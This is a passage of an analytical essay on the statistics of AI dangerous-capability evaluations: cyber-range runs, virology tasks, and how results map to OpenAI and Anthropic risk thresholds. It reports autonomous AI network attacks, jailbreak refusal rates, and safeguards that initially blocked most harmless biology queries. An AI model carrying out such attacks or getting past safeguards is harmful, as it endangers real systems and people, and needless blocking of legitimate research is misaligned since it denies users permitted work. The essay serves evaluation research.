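The last interval is easy to check. If the true success rate were $p$, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be $p^{12}$, which falls to 2.5% when $p$ is about 0.735. Lower rates are hard to reconcile with the result, but GPT-6.2 Astra could still fail one run in five.

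The intervals for the two Mythos Preview checkpoints overlap substantially. If both versions were equally good, a difference at least as large as 3 of 10 against 6 of 10 would appear about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, $p \approx 0.37$). The later checkpoint may well be better, as its three completions of Cooling Tower suggest, but its score on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself.

Suppose that the true rates really were 30% and 60%. With ten runs per model, Fisher's test would detect the difference at the usual 5% level only about 12% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the standard formula gives

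$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 42$$

runs per model, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $\bar p$ is their average. Fisher's test is stricter and would need a few more. At $85 a run, 42 runs cost about $3,600 per model, which a government institute can afford if it has enough time with the model. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy had a median of 15.4 hours each, and AISI finished testing in four days, so it must have carried out several at once.

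Laboratory trials are harder to scale up. Detecting an increase in novices' success rate from 5% to 10% with the same 80% power would take about 435 people in each group, or 870 in all, more than five times as many as in Active Site's trial.

Large differences take far fewer runs to detect. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and even three failures by Sol, compared with GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes, would give a $p$ of about 0.002.

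For some decisions, the success rate hardly matters. Kimi K3's single completion of The Last Ones, if clean, proves that the model can finish the attack, although its success rate could be below 1% or above 40%. Estimating how often an attacker would succeed takes many more runs.

### Why more runs don't replace more tasks

With 1,000 runs, AISI could measure a model's success rate on The Last Ones very precisely. It would still not know how well the model would do on a different company's network, because The Last Ones might happen to suit that model or contain a step that is unusually hard for it.

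Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. The uncertainty in the average score then has two parts. With $T$ tasks and $R$ runs on each,

$$\text{Var}(\text{mean score}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{TR}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance in the model's true success rate between tasks, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance in its results between runs on the same task. More runs shrink only the second term, so with one task the first term stays at $\sigma_b^2$ however many runs there are.

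Miller considers a case where a model's success rate on each task is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so $\sigma_b^2 = 1/12$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 1/6$. In this case, the typical error in the average depends heavily on how an evaluator divides the runs among tasks.

| Tasks | Runs on each | Total runs | Typical error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 32 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 29 points |
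| 2 | 5 | 10 | 24 points |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 18 points |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 16 points |

Ten runs spread over ten ranges would be far more informative about networks in general than 1,000 runs on one. Nobody draws ranges at random from the world's networks, so the variation between ranges is only a rough guide to the error. An evaluator who wants to know only about The Last Ones can ignore that variation and answer the question with more runs.

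Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the two parts for 16 models on 99 short programming problems, with five runs on each. About 80% of the time, a model either solved a problem in all five runs or failed it in all five. Unlimited repeats would therefore have narrowed the confidence intervals by only 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. Treating a model's 495 runs as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, the researchers couldn't reliably separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking.

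Results on long cyber tasks probably vary more from run to run than results on Zhou and colleagues' programming problems, so repeated runs are more useful. On AgentCyberRange's web tasks, GPT-5.5 found 31 flaws across three runs, 14 of them in only one run. In one network, it failed to take over a machine using a ready-made tool, then succeeded in another run by writing its own code.

Repeats are also good value when tasks are expensive to build. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per task that gives the most precision for a fixed budget:

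$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2} \times \frac{\text{cost of one task}}{\text{cost of one run}}}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a range costs $200,000 to build and each run costs $168. With Miller's figures for the two variances, the best number of runs per range is about 49, or about 15 per model if evaluators share the building cost across ten models. AISI's usual ten runs are a little low by this calculation, but having so few ranges is the larger problem. AISI acknowledges this when it compares open and closed models, and treats the results from its ranges as weaker evidence than those from its much larger set of short tasks.

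### Small gains over a long chain

The chances of completing each step multiply, so a small change in reliability on each step can greatly change how often a model finishes the task. The table shows this for 32 independent, equally difficult steps.

| Reliability at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 93% | 10% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A model that gets each step right 93% of the time would have about a one-in-three chance of finishing none of its ten runs, and an evaluator might conclude that it couldn't do the task. A successor at 98% would finish about half of its runs. The jump from no completions to five would look like a new ability, although the second model was only five points more reliable at each step. Scores of zero can hide steady improvement, which may be part of the reason progress on ranges keeps surprising evaluators. A model's failure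 on a long task therefore gives little reassurance about the next model.

The steps of a real attack aren't independent. A password found early can make several later steps easy, and a model that misses it may fail them all. Liu and colleagues describe systems that took over an internal wiki but didn't search it properly, so they never found the information they needed for the rest of the attack. Tokens spent on one step are also unavailable for later ones. A model can often retry a failed step, so failing once needn't end the run.

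Dependence between steps can considerably change a model's chance of finishing a task. Suppose that, on a 32-step task, a model chooses a good overall approach in half its runs and is then 99% reliable at each step, while in the other half it is only 93% reliable. Its average reliability is 96%, which would give a 27% chance of finishing if the steps were independent. The actual chance is about 41%, because the runs with a good approach stay 99% reliable throughout.

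Steps also differ in difficulty. A model that never fails 31 of the steps and succeeds at the other one 30% of the time will finish 30% of its runs. Only improvement on that one step would raise the rate, and a single new skill could take it to 100%. The calculation with equal steps is therefore useful for showing how sensitive completion rates are, but it predicts them poorly from success on separate short tasks.

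### Time horizons and six long tasks

Like METR, AISI tracks progress with time horizons, but it uses cyber tasks and an 80% success rate. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, given 2.5 million tokens per task.

The estimate comes from AISI's short, self-contained cyber tasks, because in May 2026 it had only two ranges. Each task has an estimate of how long an expert would need. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. A common method, and broadly the one AISI used in a later study, is to fit a curve in which the chance of success $p$ falls as the expert's time $t$ rises:

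$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\ln t$$

Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives the horizon, $h = e^{(a-\ln 4)/b}$. The method needs some failures on long tasks to estimate $b$, which measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. If a model solves nearly every task, $b$ is close to zero and the estimated horizon can become enormous.

When AISI tested the best models in the spring of 2026, only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time within the token limit and the sixth every time without it. With so few failures, AISI could put a lower bound on the models' horizons but not a useful upper one. Even if the six were a random sample of long tasks, solving all of them would be compatible with a success rate of only 54% on such tasks.

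The trend is better supported than the latest values. In February, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. METR's data on software tasks give a similar figure of 4.2 months. But AISI's estimate was eight months in November 2025, so a few new models can change the trend a lot.

When AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, the estimated horizon of the leading models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Fourteen hours is longer than any task AISI had in May, so the estimate is probably an extrapolation beyond the data. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. Steepening by that much would shorten a 4.7-month doubling time to about 2.9 months.

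The time horizons are good evidence that models' cyber ability is growing quickly, but weak evidence about exactly how long an attack the newest model can carry out. More tasks that take experts several days would help, but those are the most expensive to build and to time people on.

### Getting more from each run

Partial credit, such as a count of steps or FrontierCyber's hidden markers, is the simplest way to get more information from each run. But ten runs with 32 steps each don't amount to 320 independent results. Miller found a similar problem in reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. On one test, the correct margin of error was about three times as large as the margin calculated by treating every question as independent. Evaluators should therefore treat each run as a single unit when they calculate the margin, or each range if they want to generalise to other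 networks.

Pooling several ranges deals with the lack of tasks more directly. AgentCyberRange has eight networks, and the best systems took over nearly everything in some but got no further than the entry point in others. The result from a single network would therefore have depended heavily on which one was chosen. Eight is still a small sample, and counting the 43 machines on the attack routes doesn't make it much larger, because machines in the same network share the same obstacles.

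FrontierCyber's 226 challenges give much tighter estimates. If the challenges are independent, GPT-6 Astra's 86 solutions give a 95% interval of about 32% to 45% for its solve rate, well above GPT-5.6 Sol's 11% to 20%. The true intervals are probably wider, since several challenges may involve the same device. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* notes that one run can depend on a lucky path, which matters less across a whole suite.

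When two models attempt the same tasks, Miller recommends comparing their scores task by task. The same tasks are usually hard for both models, so taking the difference on each task cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. In one of Miller's examples, this reduces the variance of the difference by a third without any extra runs.

Adaptive stopping saves money by ending a test once more runs would add little. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool that ends a test when the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. The tool recommends collecting more data when a model's success rate appears to be below 1%, because a single success may be the most important result. In tests on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without changing the conclusions.

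Pilditch explains in *Knowing When to Stop* that those savings came from a plan with 200 questions, each repeated ten times. A range with ten planned runs has far fewer runs to cut. After 3 completions in 10, the interval is still 58 percentage points wide, so a tool that aimed for reasonable precision would require more runs. Adaptive stopping is more useful for deciding where to spend a budget. An evaluator could stop early on short tasks that a model always solves and use the money to repeat the long ones.

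### Showing that a capability is absent

Developers often want to show that a model can't do something, or does it too rarely to matter. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, turn this into a statistical test. The evaluator chooses a maximum acceptable success rate, $p_0$, and asks whether the results are good evidence that the true rate is lower. If every run fails, the number of runs needed for 95% confidence is

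$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_0)}$$

| Success rate to rule out | Failures in a row needed | Cost at $85 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | about $2,500 |
| 5% or more | 59 | about $5,000 |
| 1% or more | 299 | about $25,000 |

If a system fails a task ten times in a row, that rules out only success rates above about 26%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too little data to support the policy claims based on them. They also propose checking the evidence after each run, an approach that needs up to 40% fewer runs on average when the capability is absent.

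Choosing $p_0$ is partly a judgement about attackers. Even at a 1% success rate, someone who could make 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. For developers, the problem with a strict test is that it can fail a model that meets the limit. A model with a true success rate of 2% is within a 5% limit, but it would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in 59 runs, and so of failing a test that allows no successes.

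Very rare events are much harder to rule out. Kaur considers a developer who wants to show that a safeguard has halved the rate of harmful answers from 0.1% to 0.05%. Seeing no harmful answers to 520 prompts gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which is almost no evidence. A ratio of 1 in 20 would take about 6,000 prompts. Running that many is manageable for short questions, but 6,000 runs on a range at $85 each would cost around $510,000.

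The result applies only to the task, tools and budget that the evaluator used, no matter how many runs there are. These tests are therefore most useful for correcting claims that go beyond the data.

### Estimating ability from saturated tests

Evaluators could also get more from tests that models have already beaten. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* proposes using the transcripts of correct answers. The researchers identified the problems in past benchmark results that the three best earlier models had all solved, then used only transcripts of correct answers to those problems to predict newer models' scores on the remaining problems.

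The best method asked an AI judge to compare pairs of transcripts and say which showed more ability. Comparisons with older models of known ability turned these judgements into a score. Across 16 newer models, the squared error was 5.3 times smaller than with a baseline that used only the saturated scores. Three other methods, including one that graded each transcript separately, didn't reliably beat the baseline.

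The baseline was easy to beat because it assumed that every new model was only as good as the average older one. Assuming that models would keep improving at their usual pace might also have done better. However, the method did work consistently on the cyber tasks, where the judge relied heavily on models' reasoning and use of tools. Hiding either one made the error nearly four times as large. This reliance could limit the method's use by outside evaluators, because developers often don't release their models' full reasoning.

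The method is cheap because it reuses existing tests, and it could help evaluators decide which models need a new range most urgently. But judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which came out in early 2025 and solved problems in a new way. The Astra models' behaviour on Zero Energy was also new to AISI, so a prediction based on older models' transcripts might have underestimated the Astra models.

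## From a passed test to a judgement about threat

A threat-relevant capability is one that would materially help a real actor cause serious harm under real conditions. To treat a passed test as evidence of such a capability, an evaluator has to accept five claims, any of which could be false.

1. The success was genuine. This fails if the model cheated, remembered the answer or benefited from a fault in the test.
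2. It would recur on other targets. This fails if the task happened to suit the model.
3. The task included the steps that stop real attackers. This fails if the designers left out the hardest part.
4. The model adds to what the actor already had. This fails if the actor could have done as well without it.
5. The result could lead to severe harm at scale. This fails if the ability is real and useful but only for minor damage.

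All five have to be true together. If $C_k$ is the $k$th claim, then

$$P(\text{all five}) = P(C_1) \times P(C_2 \mid C_1) \times \dots \times P(C_5 \mid C_1, \dots, C_4)$$

An evaluator who is 80% confident in each of the five claims, given the earlier ones, should be only about 33% confident in all five together. This overall confidence can't exceed the lowest of the five individual figures, so repeating the same test does little to raise it if the main doubt is about missing steps. Low overall confidence doesn't show that the model is safe, since the model may be dangerous in ways the test didn't cover.

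### A cyber pass

GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range, in all 12 of its runs. The success looks genuine, because the marking was clear-cut and there was no known solution the model could have memorised. Because of the router error, though, the result applies to an attacker who is already inside the network.

It is less certain that the model would do as well elsewhere, because Zero Energy is one network. The best evidence comes from other tests of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Irregular reports that Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten long attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench, with an average success rate of 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also solved 38% of the challenges on FrontierCyber, which uses real products. The ability extends beyond Zero Energy, but the model probably wouldn't get a perfect score elsewhere.

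The passed test gives the weakest evidence about the steps that stop real attackers. The models didn't have to break in from outside, and no security team was trying to stop them. The attack on Hugging Face shows that AI agents can sometimes succeed despite both obstacles, but that attack involved hundreds of agents working together.

AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A state's hacking unit can probably break into networks like this already, while a criminal with little skill would gain far more if they could get past the safeguards. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the models clearly improve on earlier AI, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, although AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Some news coverage contrasted the fastest run, about five hours, with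 the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares passing a test with building it, so it doesn't show how long a human attacker would need.

Causing severe harm would take more than obtaining an administrator's password hash. The GPT-6 Astra system card lists the catastrophes OpenAI considers: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of industrial or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. Zero Energy tested none of these, but it suggests that attacks could become cheap to repeat. At the median price of $168, a thousand runs would cost about $168,000, so even attacks that rarely succeed could do a lot of damage unless someone noticed and cut off the account.

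### A biology pass

Claude Mythos 5 scored 91% on one of Anthropic's two long virology tasks. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it treated a score above 80% on these tasks as ruling the capability in. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic calls a score above 80% "notable" and treats it as one indicator among several.

The model produced a strong answer, but the marking partly rewards thorough writing. On the other task, Mythos 5 scored 77%, lower than two earlier models. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps the marking guide gives credit for, and doesn't think the model is really less capable. More detailed answers could likewise raise a score without the model being more capable.

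Results on related tasks are mixed. On a test of evading DNA screening, Mythos 5 produced workable designs that got past at least one screening method for 2 of 10 targets. Anthropic had set its lower threshold for concern at 10 of 10.

Like Zero Energy, the task omits what most often stops people. The model writes a plan, but nobody has to obtain materials or make anything work in a laboratory. In Active Site's trial, AI gave novices no clear advantage on the central laboratory tasks. The trial used weaker models from 2025, so it can't show how well people would do with Mythos 5, but its result is a good reason not to treat a plan as a finished experiment.

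Evaluators know more about what AI adds in virology than in cyber security, because they have run trials with control groups. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% could do it without AI, about 34% could do it with AI. The virology tasks involve no human participants, so a score of 91% doesn't measure how much AI would help a person.

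The link to severe harm is different for biological attacks than for cyberattacks. An attacker with a dangerous pathogen might need to succeed only once, but needs a complete plan. When Anthropic asked five teams of three to plan a catastrophic biological attack with Mythos 5's help, every plan had critical gaps.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cyber attack

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its capability thresholds, rates a model "Critical" for cyber attack if it meets either of two conditions:

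- It can find zero-days and turn them into working exploits, at every level of severity and in "many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human help.
- It can devise and carry out new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that view the night before, after a few days of internal tests and experts' assessments. It tightened controls without waiting for a firmer answer. These included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and monitoring of all Astra's work as an agent. OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new rules.

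On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. The rating requires stronger safeguards but doesn't forbid release, and OpenAI released the model two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work. On a set of attempts to trick the models into giving prohibited cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

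Most of the published evidence concerned the zero-day condition, including the attacks on a browser and an operating system and Irregular's results on phones and databases. The system card adds Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 targets based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses in its internal systems. Astra broke into 10 of them and Sol into one, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days.

Whether these targets amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems" is debatable. The definition gives no number for "many", and Irregular saw no successful attack on what it called a fully hardened target. But Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", so it agreed with OpenAI that the model was dangerous, however the targets are classified.

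AISI's support for the rating came three months later and concerned the other condition. Thesis9 reports that AISI thinks Zero Energy shows the Astra models can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Unlike the condition about zero-days, this one doesn't require "real-world" systems, so a simulated network such as a cyber range can count.

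A sceptic could still object that an attack isn't end-to-end if it starts inside the network, or that a range with Credential Guard turned off isn't hardened. I give the first objection more weight because getting in is a large part of many attacks. But the rating requires only one of the two conditions to be met, and the case for it is stronger because different kinds of evidence support each one.

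### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if it can replace the rare expertise that is now the main barrier, so that a well-funded team could do all the work without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

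In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but finds it difficult to be fully confident that it does. Given the model's general strength and the experts' reviews, Anthropic would need compelling evidence to put it in a lower category. Anthropic made a similar decision for Claude Opus 4, adding ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule the capability out.

For CB-2, Anthropic asked whether the evidence showed that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold. It concluded that the model had not crossed it but was near it.

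The strongest sign that it had crossed came from a planning exercise on a harmless subject, protecting a crop from an engineered plant disease. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using AI. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that the graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

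If specialist knowledge made no difference, non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five:

$$\frac{3}{6} \times \frac{2}{5} = 0.2$$

The result is therefore consistent with the model having closed the gap between the groups, but six teams are too few to rule out a modest advantage for specialists. Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, using two specialist teams and three others. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, though the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, according to the model's system card. Every team in both exercises had AI, so the time saved was estimated rather than measured.

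However, expert reviewers found that Mythos 5 rarely produced new ideas, was too optimistic, and sometimes carried out a plan after noticing a flaw in it. Anthropic couldn't check whether the model's biological designs would work. Anthropic also gave less weight to impressive test scores because, in its experience, AI does worse in real work than on well-defined tasks.

The evidence for Mythos 5.1 led to the same two conclusions, although its reviewers disagreed sharply. They rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, comparing it to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it a 0. The biology experts' median rating was 2.

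*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably doesn't reach CB-2, but criticises how much the determination depends on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts. The reviewers also think Anthropic may have underestimated the model on its RNA design task. The model had a budget of about $50, while the human participants had two or three hours, which would cost $150 to $250 an hour. The reviewers are most concerned that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks.

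Whether Mythos 5 crosses the CB-2 threshold also depends on how Anthropic words it. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-funded expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. That isn't enough for CB-2, which requires the model to replace scarce experts. If the threshold covered substantial help to experts, the same evidence could put Mythos 5 above it. Anthropic revised the wording in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern".

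Anthropic added safeguards for both kinds of risk. The public version of the model, Claude Fable 5, has classifiers that limit advanced biological research as well as help with known weapons. Only vetted users can use the full biological abilities of Mythos 5. The finding that the model had not crossed CB-2 therefore affected its release less than one might expect.

### Should a pass be enough?

When a threshold describes a task, there is a good argument for treating a clean pass as decisive. The developer chose the wording in advance so that it couldn't later argue that the threshold didn't apply. If it could then demand proof that a real attacker would succeed, it could always find some missing step, and the threshold might never take effect. OpenAI's two conditions describe what a model can do and don't mention an attacker or a victim, so applying them doesn't require evidence about attackers'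 other resources.

This argument is convincing for deciding whether to apply the safeguards the developer promised, but it doesn't show that a pass predicts attacks. Whether the threshold marks a serious danger depends on how well the task was chosen, and people still have to judge what counts as "hardened" or "many".

Carter Musheno, an intern at CSIS, argues that an impressive skill is dangerous only if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". In Musheno's analogy, each actor has a ladder made of money, skill, materials and access, and must reach a gate, where the harm becomes feasible. A model adds rungs, but the same rungs that take an equipped laboratory to the gate might leave a novice far below it.

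One of Musheno's examples is a study in which researchers used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 worked. That is a real advance for a team with a laboratory, specially trained models and the skill to screen hundreds of candidates, but a beginner has none of these.

The point can be written as a sum over types of actor. If there are $N_a$ attempts by actors of type $a$, then

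$$\text{extra successes} = \sum_a N_a \left(p_a^{\text{with AI}} - p_a^{\text{without AI}}\right)$$

In an invented example, AI raises the success rate of 20 expert teams from 60% to 70%, and that of 10,000 novices from 0.01% to 0.1%. The experts gain two successes and the novices gain nine, although almost every novice still fails. An expert team's success might also do far more harm than a novice's. A test that doesn't specify who is using the AI could not distinguish between these two effects.

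Measuring uplift for each type of actor is the best way to estimate a threat, but it is hard to require before taking action, because trials are slow and evaluators can't recruit real criminals or spies. Uplift to a person is also the wrong measure when the model acts by itself, as it did at Hugging Face. Musheno allows for this by counting the model as a possible actor.

Others think the tests are still too unrealistic to provide much evidence about threats. Both passed tests described above support this view, because they leave out the steps most likely to stop an attacker. Zero Energy only partly addresses the complaint by Armadin's David Slater that tests can't yet measure damage in a real environment. Anthropic's experience that AI does worse in real work also supports this view.

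But unrealistic conditions can also make a model look weaker. Real attackers may have more time, more agents and skilled people to help when a model gets stuck. The lack of defenders in the test is a reason to doubt that Astra would succeed against a well-run company, but not evidence that it would fail.

### Safeguards before proof

A developer can also act while these questions are still open. Let $p$ be the probability that a model has a threat-relevant capability, $L$ the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and $C$ the cost of the safeguards. Leaving aside other effects, the safeguards are worth having if

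$$pL > C \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If a measure would prevent harm 20 times its cost, a probability above 5% is enough to justify it. If a measure costs half as much as the harm it would prevent, as a long halt to all releases might, the probability has to be above 50%. An evaluator who is 33% confident in the five claims could therefore support safeguards and oppose a halt without being inconsistent.

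Acting early can substantially hinder harmless research. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because dangerous work can look like ordinary research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. It continued to block work such as virology and toxicology, which can be used for good or harm. The size of the cut suggests that the original safeguards stopped a great deal of harmless work by researchers. They could still have been the right choice at launch, when Anthropic's classifiers were less precise.

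Intermediate warning levels could make early action less arbitrary. A developer would keep its existing thresholds and add lower ones, each tied to a specific measure. For example, it might restrict some biology work once a model cut the time experts needed for a harmless planning task by a set amount, or once people needed to correct fewer than a set number of critical errors. A developer can measure both without anyone building a weapon.

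The main argument for warning levels is that it is easy to conclude that a model hasn't crossed a threshold like CB-2. An evaluator needs evidence about nearly every stage of a weapon's development to show that a model can replace a specialist throughout, but one serious weakness may be enough to conclude that it can't. With a warning level, evidence about a single obstacle could lead to action. The developer would also commit to a response before seeing the results, whereas Anthropic chose its additional safeguards for Mythos 5 at its own discretion.

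Lower levels would have their own problems. Models may pass them so quickly that the levels soon no longer distinguish one model from another. Small trials are also noisy, and a rule based on whether non-specialists beat specialists would have produced different results for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, even though Anthropic considers the later model slightly more capable. A good trigger would need more participants, or several measures that have to agree. The commitment would also do little to constrain a developer that could rewrite the level just before a model reached it.

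### Facts, wording and the price of error

People who disagree about whether a model is dangerous may be disagreeing about different things. More testing helps with only some of them.

| Dispute | What it depends on | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Could the Astra models get past an alert security team? | Facts | Running Zero Energy with defenders |
| Does an attack that starts inside the network count as end-to-end? | Wording | A definition that states the starting point |
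| How much would Mythos 5 help a novice in a laboratory? | Facts | A new trial on harmless tasks |
| Does speeding up experts count, or only replacing them? | Wording | A threshold for each |
| Should a developer block harmless research to stop rare misuse? | Price of error | Estimates of both costs, and a decision about who bears them |

Irregular and OpenAI disagree partly about what counts as a hardened system. A shared list of the protections such a system must have would settle that part of the disagreement, and further tests could then show how many such systems Astra can break into.

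In biology, evaluators can run better trials with harmless materials, but they can't responsibly build a new weapon to find out whether a model's design works. Decisions about CB-2 will therefore continue to depend heavily on expert judgement and on how much harmless research people are willing to give up for safety.
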